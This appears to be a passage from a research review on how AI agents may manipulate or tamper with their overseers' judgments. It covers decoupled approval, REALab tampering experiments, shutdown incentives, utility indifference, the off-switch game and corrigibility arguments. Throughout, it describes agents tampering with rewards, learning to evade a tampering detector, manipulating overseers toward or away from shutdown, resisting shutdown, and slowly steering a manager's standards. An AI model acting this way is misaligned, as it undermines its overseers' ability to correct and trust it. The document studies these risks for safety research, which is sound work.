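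A penalty for pushing people into rivers would also work here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify such a penalty. The agent also adapts to accidents. When it had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path because it was now clear. This adaptability is less desirable with an overseer, because an assistant that accidentally changed its manager's opinion would then exploit the change.

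The objective also doesn't prevent flattery that the manager already rewards, because it addresses only changes to the judge, whereas most of the behavior Williams and colleagues found in chatbots was feedback gaming.

### Side effects on opinions

An agent with no reason to change someone's opinion may still change it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call *stability*, which means that behavior not aimed at the delicate state is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

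"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" tests its method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used to study myopic training. It treats users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as ordinary, on the view that a platform may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. When the outer loop compares recommenders and copies the best ones, it scores them as if users' interests had followed a default course.

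Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with comparable accuracy and about the same change in loyalty. Three ways of setting the default gave similar results: simulating interests under a random recommender, applying a simple rule for how interests usually develop, and freezing them at their starting point. The simulation did marginally better than the other two.

The method removed the recommender's incentive to change users' interests, but that incentive caused only part of the drift. The simulation also makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender caused more because it showed people the same topics more often.

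Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be stable in the required sense, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. However, this stability could fail if the content a person finds most interesting happens to radicalize them. A recommender that aims only to interest the person would then radicalize them consistently, as a side effect.

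The case for stability looks weaker for an overseer's judgments of unfamiliar work. In the pricing experiments, people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for a keyboard, even though the numbers weren't chosen to influence them. Random numbers push different people in different directions, whereas an assistant's habits push the same way every week. If one assistant writes everything the manager reads, there are also no competing influences. Researchers can show that a system is unstable by finding a harmful example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is stable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable.

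### A manager who has read two different reports

The objective also needs a quantity that nobody can usually measure. Suppose the assistant's first report goes into a shared archive and later reports build on it. The report affects the second week's grade through both what the archive contains and what the manager thinks. To score a persuasive first report, the trainer needs to know what the second week's grade would be if the archive held that report but the manager had instead read the careful one and everything that would have followed it.

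An experiment can give some managers the persuasive report and others the careful one, but it can't produce a case where the manager's judgment developed under one report and the work developed under the other, because the two affect each other every week. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when experiments can reveal the effects of such combinations, and conclude that they generally can't beyond a single time step. A simulator can compute these effects by running both histories with the same random events, but someone must first build an accurate simulator of the manager.

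In practice, designers would have to approximate the default course of the manager's opinion. An approximation still removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on the agent's action, since the agent gains nothing by changing the real opinion. But a poor approximation gives wrong scores. For example, if it predicts that the manager would have stopped caring about sources anyway, the agent scores well for quick reports. Designers must also observe at least part of the manager's state of mind and decide which parts count as delicate, which is an ethical decision as much as a technical one.

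### Grading a draft the assistant did not send

*Decoupled approval* avoids much of this modeling. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to evaluate the other, and training reinforces only the one it asked about. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective in which the default policy is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time.

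Suppose a careful report deserves an 8 and a flattering one a 5, but receiving a flattering report puts the manager in a mood that adds 4 points to the next grade. If the manager grades the report that the assistant sent, the flattering report gets a 9 and beats the careful one. If the manager instead grades a separate draft, and the assistant sends flattering reports with probability $p$, the manager's mood adds $4p$ points on average to either kind of draft, so the careful draft stays 3 points ahead whatever $p$ is.

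The general argument is similar. Let $k$ be the draft, $\delta(s,k)$ the overseer's real approval of it in situation $s$, and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the agent took. The expected training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

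The last factor is always zero, so the distortion drops out. This requires the distortion to add the same amount to every draft's grade.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) tests such designs in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's reward and the agent can move the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones, a difference like that between an overseer's passing mood and a lasting change of opinion. In one task, small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The "approval" came from a neural network that had already learned the task and was not set up to penalize tampering.

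| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
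| Rewards the agent can't falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agents were myopic, so they gathered apples as intended but picked up a block when their route took them next to one. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced the tampering rate to that of an agent with secure rewards, and that agent presumably disturbed the blocks only by accident.

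The tampering detector missed no tampering by an agent it hadn't been used to train. But an agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. A company that punished its assistant for detected manipulation would likewise risk teaching it to manipulate without being detected.

Myopia prevented much of the tampering in this experiment because the blocks were mostly out of the agent's way. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering is harder to avoid when the task itself requires talking to the person who gives the feedback. The research assistant's task requires this every week.

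### Drafts that argue for themselves

Decoupled approval is less suited to an agent that changes what its overseer values, because such a change doesn't raise all grades equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback on queries about that same action, and they acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this case. Suppose that sending an essay on the value of speed adds 4 points to that week's grade for any draft arguing for speed, and nothing to other drafts. A draft arguing for speed averages $5 + 4p$, where $p$ is how often the assistant sends the essay. This is more than the careful draft's 8 only if $p$ is above three-quarters, so an assistant that rarely sends the essay would learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that, for similar reasons, their method often works even where the proof doesn't apply.

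The protection is weaker if the change lasts. If one essay permanently persuades the manager, every later draft that argues for speed gets a 9, so training favors those drafts no matter how rarely the assistant sends essays like that one.

Another difficulty is that a manager has to read a draft to grade it, whereas a robot's overseer can judge a proposal to move a block before anyone moves it. A persuasive draft sways the manager whether or not the assistant "sends" it, so asking for a grade distorts the grade. Hudson relies on similar timing, with the reward arriving after the agent chooses an action but before it acts, and notes that tampering can happen before the action if it occurs outside the intended channels. A second person could grade the drafts to avoid influencing the manager, but the assistant would then have a reason to persuade the second person.

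MONA's approval must also come from the overseer's judgment of an action rather than from the action's observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the reward that a separate, frozen agent went on to collect after each action, multi-step reward hacking returned.

### Four rules for a judge who may change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. Optimizing real-time, final or initial reward can favor unwanted influence on those preferences, and so can optimizing over a one-step horizon. The other four objectives are meant to avoid this problem.

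*Natural-shift reward* scores each step by the judgment the person would have had by then if the agent had always done nothing. It is a path-specific, long-horizon objective, and it avoids locking people into their first opinions. But an agent maximizing it still pushes Derek into becoming a poet, a life he will hate, because he would have kept approving of poetry if left alone. The agent also shows clickbait every time, because a user who never lost trust prefers clickbait to news, and the loss of trust does not affect the score.

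Under a *constraint of no influence*, the agent maximizes real-time reward but may use only policies under which the person's judgment develops exactly as it would have without the agent.

A *privileged reward* uses one judgment that the designers consider correct, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The difficulty then lies in choosing that judgment, and the agent can still move the person's own judgment away from it, as with Derek.

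The last rule, which the paper calls ParetoUD, accepts influence that every version of the person would accept. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in state $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. Among these policies, the agent picks one that no other beats for some version of the person without being worse for another.

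| Rule | Bob and conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry | Diana and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shift reward | Leave him alone | Push him to become a poet | Don't nudge |
| No influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Don't nudge |
| Privileged reward, original judgment | Leave him alone | Push him to become a poet | Don't nudge |
| Privileged reward, changed judgment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge |
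| Acceptable to every version | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Don't nudge |

The two rules in this table that never cause harm also never act. ParetoUD can act when a person's different selves agree enough. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows the agent to encourage either career. A ban on all influence would leave Taylor undecided.

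Under ParetoUD, an agent's behavior must be acceptable by the standards of every state of mind the agent could bring about in a person, including those that only manipulation would produce. For example, it must be acceptable by the standards Bob would have if he believed conspiracy theories, even if nobody ever converts him. A more persuasive agent can bring about more states of mind, so its behavior must meet more sets of standards.

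The rule can also be too permissive, because it compares each policy only with doing nothing. Suppose that without the assistant the manager gets no reports, which every version of the manager scores at 0. The original manager scores the ten-week persuasive plan at 51, and the persuaded one scores it at perhaps 90. Both score careful reports at 80. Both managers prefer either plan to no reports, but they disagree about which plan is better, so the rule permits persuasion. If a human analyst would otherwise provide careful reports, also scored at 80, the original manager would veto persuasion. The protection therefore depends on having a decent alternative to the agent, which people who have come to rely on an AI for work they can't do themselves may not have.

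### An overseer the agent has no reason to teach

An objective that disregards changes to the manager removes one obstacle to teaching, because a lesson that makes the manager more demanding no longer lowers the assistant's score in later weeks.

But the assistant also gains nothing from the lesson's later benefits. Suppose the manager gives the lesson a 6 because it isn't the report they asked for, and in June the lesson helps them catch a fabricated source. That benefit comes through the manager's improved judgment, the path the designers removed, so the assistant writes an ordinary report and gets an 8. A manager who already wants lessons can ask for them and grade them well, so the loss falls mainly on people who don't know that lessons would help them. The main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot is to change people, and Carroll and colleagues accept that natural-shift reward and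 the constraint of no influence both forgo improving people beyond where they would have got on their own.

Overseers may also need this help to oversee. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and suggest two possible ways to get it when the work is hard. In amplification, the trained agent itself assists the supervisor, and in debate, the structure of the task makes judging easier. Both work by changing what the supervisor believes, so a strict ban on influence would rule them out.

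Designers could try to protect the manager's values but leave the manager's beliefs open to influence. The assistant would then have a reason to correct false beliefs when doing so raised its grades, and the same reason to create them. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible fix, scoring the agent by what the person would say if their beliefs were correct. This is feasible when the question is whether a cited article exists, but for a new kind of forecast that only the assistant understands, the designers would already need to know the right answer.

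## Corrigible designs and the ban on manipulating overseers

A corrigible agent accepts correction, but it may be able to change the judgment of the overseer who corrects it. Some designers assume that this judgment stays fixed, some protect it with a rule, and others leave it open to influence.

### The requirement not to manipulate

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its standard definition of a corrigible agent. Under it, the agent accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds other agents only if they are corrigible too.

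The definition includes a ban on manipulation because most goals give an agent a reason to manipulate. Suppose programmers give an agent one goal and later realize they meant another. The agent would better achieve its current goal if they left that goal in place, so it has a reason to convince them that the two goals are the same.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious repair of subtracting points for manipulation, because the agent would still gain from changing the programmers' beliefs and so have a reason to search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They think building a system that runs such a search is a mistake even if the search finds nothing. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In the REALab experiments, the agent that learned to move the blocks without setting off the tampering detector had found a method of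 this kind.

### What to pay for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The designers must decide how many points the agent gets for shutting down when somebody presses it.

Suppose the research assistant expects 40 points if it goes on working, and there is a 50% chance that its manager will switch it off. It can reassure the manager, which cuts that chance to 10% but takes effort that lowers its score for working to 38. If a shutdown is worth $c$ points, leaving the manager alone is worth $20 + 0.5c$ and reassurance is worth $0.9 \times 38 + 0.1c$. The assistant therefore reassures the manager whenever $c$ is below 35.5. If it could instead alarm the manager with the same effort, raising the chance of a shutdown to 90%, it would do so whenever $c$ is above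 40.5.

Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent will make sacrifices to prevent its shutdown if the reward for being shut down is low enough, and to bring it about if the reward is high enough. They warn that an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it.

If the payment is between 35.5 and 40.5, the assistant doesn't try to influence the manager, but only because doing so takes effort. As that effort falls, the safe range shrinks toward exactly 40, and adding a reassuring sentence to a report the assistant is already writing takes almost no effort. The right payment also changes whenever the assistant's prospects change.

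Hudson observed what happened when agents picking fruit in a small grid got too large a bonus for being updated. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that taught the agent to pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the large bonus often ignored ripe fruit right next to them and went after the supervised fruit.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents whose goal is to be shut down. It argues that their incentive to manipulate people into shutting them down is not so serious, because an agent with access to its own shutdown button would press it. That seems right, but anyone who wants work from such an agent has to keep the button out of its reach for a while. During that time, the agent has a reason to influence the people who can press it.

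### Compensation for being switched off

*Utility indifference*, a method that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, sets the payment automatically. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down. After a first action $a_1$, the agent's utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

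$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

If the assistant expects 40 points from working and 5 from shutting down, $f$ is 35, so it expects 40 either way. If it instead expects 400 from working, $f$ rises to 395. In the first case, reassuring the manager would lower the assistant's total from 40 to 38 whether or not the manager pressed the button, so the assistant never gains by changing the odds of a press. In terms of causal influence diagrams, the method removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction.

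However, the method also removes the agent's reason to keep the shutdown button working. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because $f$ makes up for whatever it would lose under $U_S$ if they didn't.

The agent can also exploit the compensation. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 on tails as well, so it builds the arm.

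The agent doesn't care how often its overseer presses the shutdown button, but it does care when. An assistant of this kind would gain from a manager who switched it off when a project was failing and left it on when the project was going well. Soares and colleagues point out that if people tended to shut the agent down after news it considered good, it would have an incentive to modify those people.

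Utility indifference also leaves the overseer's other judgments open to influence. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure nobody will press it. An assistant that collects weekly grades would therefore still gain from the persuasive report.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* treats the button as the simplest case of the general problem of making an agent's goals depend on facts without giving it an incentive to manipulate those facts. A manager's opinion of what makes a good report is a much more complicated fact than the position of a button.

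### Why an uncertain agent asks

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give an agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. A robot can take an action that is worth $U$ to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximize the person's utility but doesn't know $U$. If the person allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, then waiting is worth $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than $U$ or 0. Taking expectations,

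$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a traveler. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she will like the hotel, but asking is still slightly better.

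The result depends on her answer being informative. A switch that lightning trips at random tells the robot nothing about $U$. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, whatever is at stake, the values become:

| Possible worth to the traveler | Book at once | Ask, if her answer is always right | Ask, if it is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 |

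In the bottom row, a 10% error rate is enough to make the assistant book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The experiments with swapped photographs and jams would give a capable agent some reason to treat adults who are judging something unfamiliar a little more like the toddler.

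Neth adds that even when the person is reliable, an agent can have good reason to refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

The game also assumes that $U$ is already fixed when the robot moves. Under that assumption, the robot has a reason not to manipulate the traveler's choice because, as in direct learning, it would learn nothing from a forced answer.

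This protection disappears if the assistant can change what the traveler enjoys. Suppose it can make her like expensive hotels more, so that any booking is worth 30 points more to her. The range shifts from between −40 and 60 to between −10 and 90, and the value of asking rises to 40.5. If the assistant's objective counts her utility after the change, it gains 22.5 points by changing her tastes, and it still asks her permission and obeys her answer afterward. Neth sets this possibility aside but notes that an assistant might have an incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy, and that being able to switch it off wouldn't solve the problem.

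### Learning the answer another way

In the off-switch game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. If the assistant could work out the traveler's tastes exactly from ten years of bookings, acting without asking would be worth 18, compared with 15.4 for asking someone who is wrong one time in ten.

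Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one and that its programmers know which. It begins to pursue the first, sees the programmers walk toward the shutdown button, and concludes that the first is wrong. If its only other choice were a compromise between the remaining two, it might well prefer to shut down and let the programmers pursue the right one. But it would do better to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one itself. An AI that expects to learn the right function later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

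The AI defers to people only because it believes that what they do depends on which function is right. If it believes that, it can learn this by watching them, so designing it to believe it can't would remove its reason to defer.

According to Arbital, an AI that had learned the right utility function would do no harm by acting on it, but as of 2017 nobody had formally proposed starting assumptions that would reliably lead an AI to that function. An AI with bad assumptions would finish learning with the wrong goal and treat its overseers' alarm as something it had already taken into account. It would no longer need their judgment as evidence, but it may still gain by fooling people into thinking it shares their values, because that keeps them from interfering.

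### Making the overseer's power the goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training models whose only overriding aim is to empower a particular person, the *principal*, to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would accept shutdown or new goals without resistance, deception or manipulation. It would point out its own flaws and ask for advice before taking irreversible steps. In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. The principal may have left it open on purpose, but the agent closes it and tells the principal, because food can be warmed up later but spoiled food can't be saved. The paper sets out plans for training and testing such models but reports no results.

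Corrigible designs protect the overseer's judgment with a rule against manipulation. In Harms's original mathematical version, the agent's score depends on the principal's power and on how close the principal's values stay to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This prevents the agent from defending the principal against manipulation by anyone else. If a propagandist would have changed the principal's mind had the agent done nothing, the agent scores best when the principal's mind changes in the same way. In the extreme case, the agent would make that change itself.

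Harms suggested comparing the principal's values with what they would be if the agent paused for only a moment. This would let the agent build the principal a fortress against propaganda on request. But the rule would probably still allow slow influence, because each small change becomes part of the starting point for the next comparison. The rule also doesn't protect the principal's choices, so an agent might gain by steering the principal toward orders that are easier to carry out, without changing their values.

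Harms later found a worse error in the measure of power, which was meant to reward the agent when the principal's actions make a difference. As a baseline, the formula subtracts how well things go, judged by a randomly drawn set of values, when the principal's actions express the principal's real values. An agent can therefore raise its score by making outcomes as bad as possible in those cases, which are the usual ones because people's actions usually express their values. None of the other researchers who read the original work seem to have noticed the error. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than a full account of human values, but recommends keeping the formula only as a warning.

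*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that the agent and its principal design the agent's next version together, and only the principal's wishes stop the agent from changing that version as it likes. This gives the agent "a strong incentive to allow or encourage the human to make certain mistakes". Harms relies on the preference against manipulation to counter this incentive, so the approach needs a good definition of manipulation, even though it was meant to avoid having to define human values.

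### Five ranked objectives and a vigilant human

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: wait for approval before acting, keep the off switch working, say only true things, avoid irreversible side effects, and do its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating any of the first four. Nayebi proves that an optimal agent obeys all four, even when the human makes mistakes. If the agent learns the objectives with small errors, the probability that it violates one of the four is bounded.

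Nayebi proves that an agent's being corrigible and its benefiting people do not imply each other. To show that people benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions. *Caution* means that switching the agent off is not harmful in itself. *Vigilance* means that the human always switches the agent off when its action is worse in expectation than a shutdown, given what the human has seen and what the agent has told them.

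Vigilance is a demanding assumption. The expectation takes the agent's policy into account, so a vigilant manager would allow for what the assistant tends to leave out, and a manager who takes a one-sided report at face value is not vigilant. The rule about truth does little to help, because it requires only that each sentence be true, and an assistant can obey it while citing just the studies that favor its conclusion. Nayebi suggests implementing the rule with tests of factual accuracy, which would also miss this selective citation.

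Nayebi's model also does not represent an overseer whose standards change. The value of an action depends on the state of the world, by the same function in every round. The multi-round version includes a "control meter" that tracks the gradual loss of human control, but designers set in advance how much each kind of action raises it. The essay against source-checking would raise the meter only if the designers had already recognized such essays as risky.

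### Corrections through proper channels

Hudson's corrigibility transformation rewards an agent with the return it would expect if it refused all updates. The transformation covers only updates that arrive through proper channels, which designers can define as widely or narrowly as they like. In one of the grids, the agent was meant to accept proper shutdown requests and disable improper ones. If the company defined the proper channel as a web form, the assistant could be just as willing to prevent the manager from correcting it in a meeting.

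An agent that can refuse updates without penalty won't give anything up to block them. But Hudson notes in a footnote that this option doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so requires no sacrifice, so designers should make the update channel impossible to disrupt without one. A company can protect a web form in this way, but not the manager's willingness to fill it in, because the assistant can add a reassuring sentence to a report without giving anything up.

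The transformation does not distinguish between the ways a developer's mind might change. Hudson lists changes in the developer's preferences among the reasons for an update, and says that AI systems might cause such changes by working as intended, for example by helping moral philosophers make progress. An assistant with the transformed goal would accept a manager's update whether it had taught the manager or worn them down. Hudson also acknowledges that accepting updates helps only if somebody can work out a good one, which may be impossible when the agent's work is beyond human understanding.

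### A rule in plain words

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, relies on a rule against manipulation and on the model's judgment in applying it. Under the constitution, Claude should not deceive or manipulate the people and organizations it answers to, and should influence their beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It may openly disagree and may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction through lies or sabotage. Claude can therefore still teach its overseers, which a ban on all influence would prevent.

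The document also suggests that if Claude is influencing people in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This check closely resembles Breakey's sunlight test. It should work best against plans the model knows it has, and is weaker against habits that training has reinforced, because the model may see nothing to disclose. For example, the therapy chatbot that defended its harmful replies as good for the user would probably have passed.

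## Does the basin-of-attraction argument assume a fixed overseer?

Any rule against manipulation probably has gaps, but they would matter less if a roughly corrigible agent helped its overseers find and close them. Paul Christiano argued that it would in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* (not to be confused with the 2015 paper of the same title by Soares and colleagues). He described corrigibility as a *basin of attraction*, meaning a set of starting points from which correction leads to the same end state. Here, the end state is an agent that wants what its overseer wants. Whether that is good depends partly on whether the overseer's wishes stay the same.

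### Why errors should shrink

Christiano's argument concerns act-based agents, which act on their overseer's preferences about what to do next. It has four steps.

1. Overseers want to be able to correct their AI systems. They want to know what the systems are doing, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in control. An agent that acts on their preferences will act on these too.
2. These preferences are easy to predict. An agent needs only a rough model of people to know that they want it to switch off when they press the button, and that they don't want it to lie.
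3. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. It will therefore help with corrections. When it helps to build a successor, it will aim at the overseer's preferences and not at its own rough copy of them.
4. Each version should therefore be closer than the last, and designers only have to start close enough.

Suppose the research assistant thinks its manager wants a source for every claim, when the manager wants sources only for surprising ones. An agent attached to its current idea of what the manager wants would keep adding citations and build successors that did the same. Christiano's agent knows that the manager would want it to understand those wishes correctly, so it asks which claims need sources.

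He contrasts this with an agent that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. If those values differ even slightly, the two become adversaries. He also concedes that the valley is a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, and an agent that learns corrigibility from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned system can.

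The argument relies on the overseer's preferences in three ways. In step 1, the overseer wants to be able to correct the agent. In step 2, the agent avoids lying because the overseer would object. In step 3, the overseer's preferences are the target against which the agent's approximation improves. If the manager stops caring about sources, that target, the bottom of the valley, moves. If the manager stops caring about checking the assistant, the valley's sides flatten too, since the assistant accepted correction only because the manager wanted it to.

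### An illustration with two moving parties

This example uses made-up numbers. Let a number from 0 to 1 stand for how much weight the manager puts on sources. The manager starts at 1, and the assistant's idea of what the manager wants starts at 0. Each week the assistant moves halfway toward the manager's current view. If $a$ is the assistant's position and $h$ the manager's,

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \tfrac12 (h_t - a_t).$$

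The manager might not move, might move a tenth of the way toward the assistant each week, or might move a tenth of the way toward 0 each week because something, such as colleagues, fatigue or the assistant's essays, keeps steering them there.

| Week | Manager stays put (assistant / manager) | Each moves toward the other | Something steers the manager toward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
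| 1 | 0.50 / 1 | 0.50 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.35 |
| 30 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.04 |

When the agent and the manager move toward each other, $a + 5h$ stays constant. It starts at 5, so they meet where $6h = 5$, at about 0.83, and the manager has given up a sixth of the original standard. If the manager moved only a hundredth of the way each week, they would meet at 0.98, so the drift is small when the agent learns much faster than it influences the manager.

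Steady steering is different because it brings the manager to 0 at any speed. The assistant follows the manager down, and from the second week on the two are never more than 0.12 apart, so their agreement doesn't show that the target held. After three weeks the gap is 0.125 if the manager stays put, 0.064 if each moves toward the other, and 0.026 if something is steering the manager. A developer who measured success by how little the two disagreed would therefore rank the steered pair first.

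### Would people object?

Christiano's argument allows for overseers who change. Commenting on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Wei Dai asked whether an AI should be corrigible to its original user or its current one. Dai argued that with the original user there is no basin, because nothing pushes the AI back once it has convinced the user of something wrong. Dai added that with the current user, the basin moves and the AI can push it. Christiano answered, "Definitely current user". He aims for an AI that changes people's values only in the ways they want, so that they do no worse than they would by reflecting on their own.

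Christiano gives three reasons to expect this. First, people already object to manipulation. He would not want an AI to choose its actions so as to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. Second, an agent can predict that objection. He argues that judging from a description of a plan whether it misleads somebody is much easier than inventing the deception, and that it gets easier as agents get smarter. Third, overseers can ask questions. If Christiano asks the AI what it is trying to achieve and it says it wants him to believe X, he can tell it to stop. If it hides its purpose, more questions should reveal inconsistencies unless it maintains an elaborate set of lies. He hopes this leaves no unclear cases between a corrigible AI and a thoroughly deceptive one.

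This is a good answer to the problem of an agent that plans to shape its overseer's judgment. An assistant that judges its plans by the manager's current views would drop its plan to write an essay against source-checking. But *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* warns that the idea is much less simple than it sounds.

Probing looks for purposes, so it works less well on influence that nobody recognizes. The assistant that writes short reports to get better grades has no purpose concerning its manager's patience. If asked what it is trying to do, it could honestly answer that it wants to write a clear report. A description of that report wouldn't mention the manager's patience a year later, so there would be nothing to object to. An AI that does intend to influence someone can also give a true but useless answer. In Armstrong's example, an AI that is manipulating a man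 who is writing his will says it is helping him write it to the best of his abilities. Overseers also can't always tell that their own views have changed, if the choice-blindness experiments are a guide.

Dai describes an AI that openly tells its user it thinks he should consider valuing X, and offers to present the arguments on both sides. The AI is sincere, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to explain them clearly also make them very convincing. The user asks every question he can think of, gets honest answers and ends up convinced of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen and said that people reasoning alone can go wrong too. Dai replied that he was asking only for an AI as good at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, not for one that never made moral errors.

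The reply also assumes that the overseer has not already changed. Suppose the assistant persuaded its manager last year that checking its work is a waste of time. The manager no longer asks probing questions, and an act-based agent would correctly predict that the manager won't object to a report nobody can check. Christiano's defense in any week depends on its having worked in earlier weeks. If no unwelcome influence gets through in week one, the manager in week two would still object to it, and so on. One failure can weaken the defense in every later week if it makes the manager less interested in noticing such influence. Other failures may not, since a manager who has stopped caring about sources may still hate being manipulated.

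One refinement is to aim at something steadier than current approval. The forum comment *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* describes this target as the wishes about the near future that a person would reach after thinking at length. It compares this to AlphaZero, a chess program whose initial choice of move differs from its choice after a long search. Such reflection should filter out moods, fatigue and some flattery. But it starts from the person's current beliefs, so a manager who now believes that checking is pointless will carry that belief into the reflection, which might or might not correct it.

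Slow change is the hardest case. Suppose the manager would notice if their standard fell by 0.15 in a week. In the steered example it never falls by more than 0.1 in a week, so the manager never notices, although by the second week it is 0.19 below where it began. Comparing the standard with a record from the start will reveal the change, but week-to-week comparisons never will, and probing questions are more like week-to-week comparisons. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes a system that does exactly what people tell it but "just curates what it gets told", and calls recommendation algorithms a primitive version. Christiano can say that an overseer would object on learning that such a system curates on purpose, but if it curates out of habit, the overseer would find little to object to in any single week.

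### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong questions whether there is always an overseer to be corrigible to. He imagines a valet whose aging billionaire employer is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. Putting one grandnephew's best pictures on top would be manipulation, and choosing a representative selection is better. But the billionaire might say he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also likes flattery and could coax him into admitting it. Or the billionaire might be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. The valet could then defer to the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

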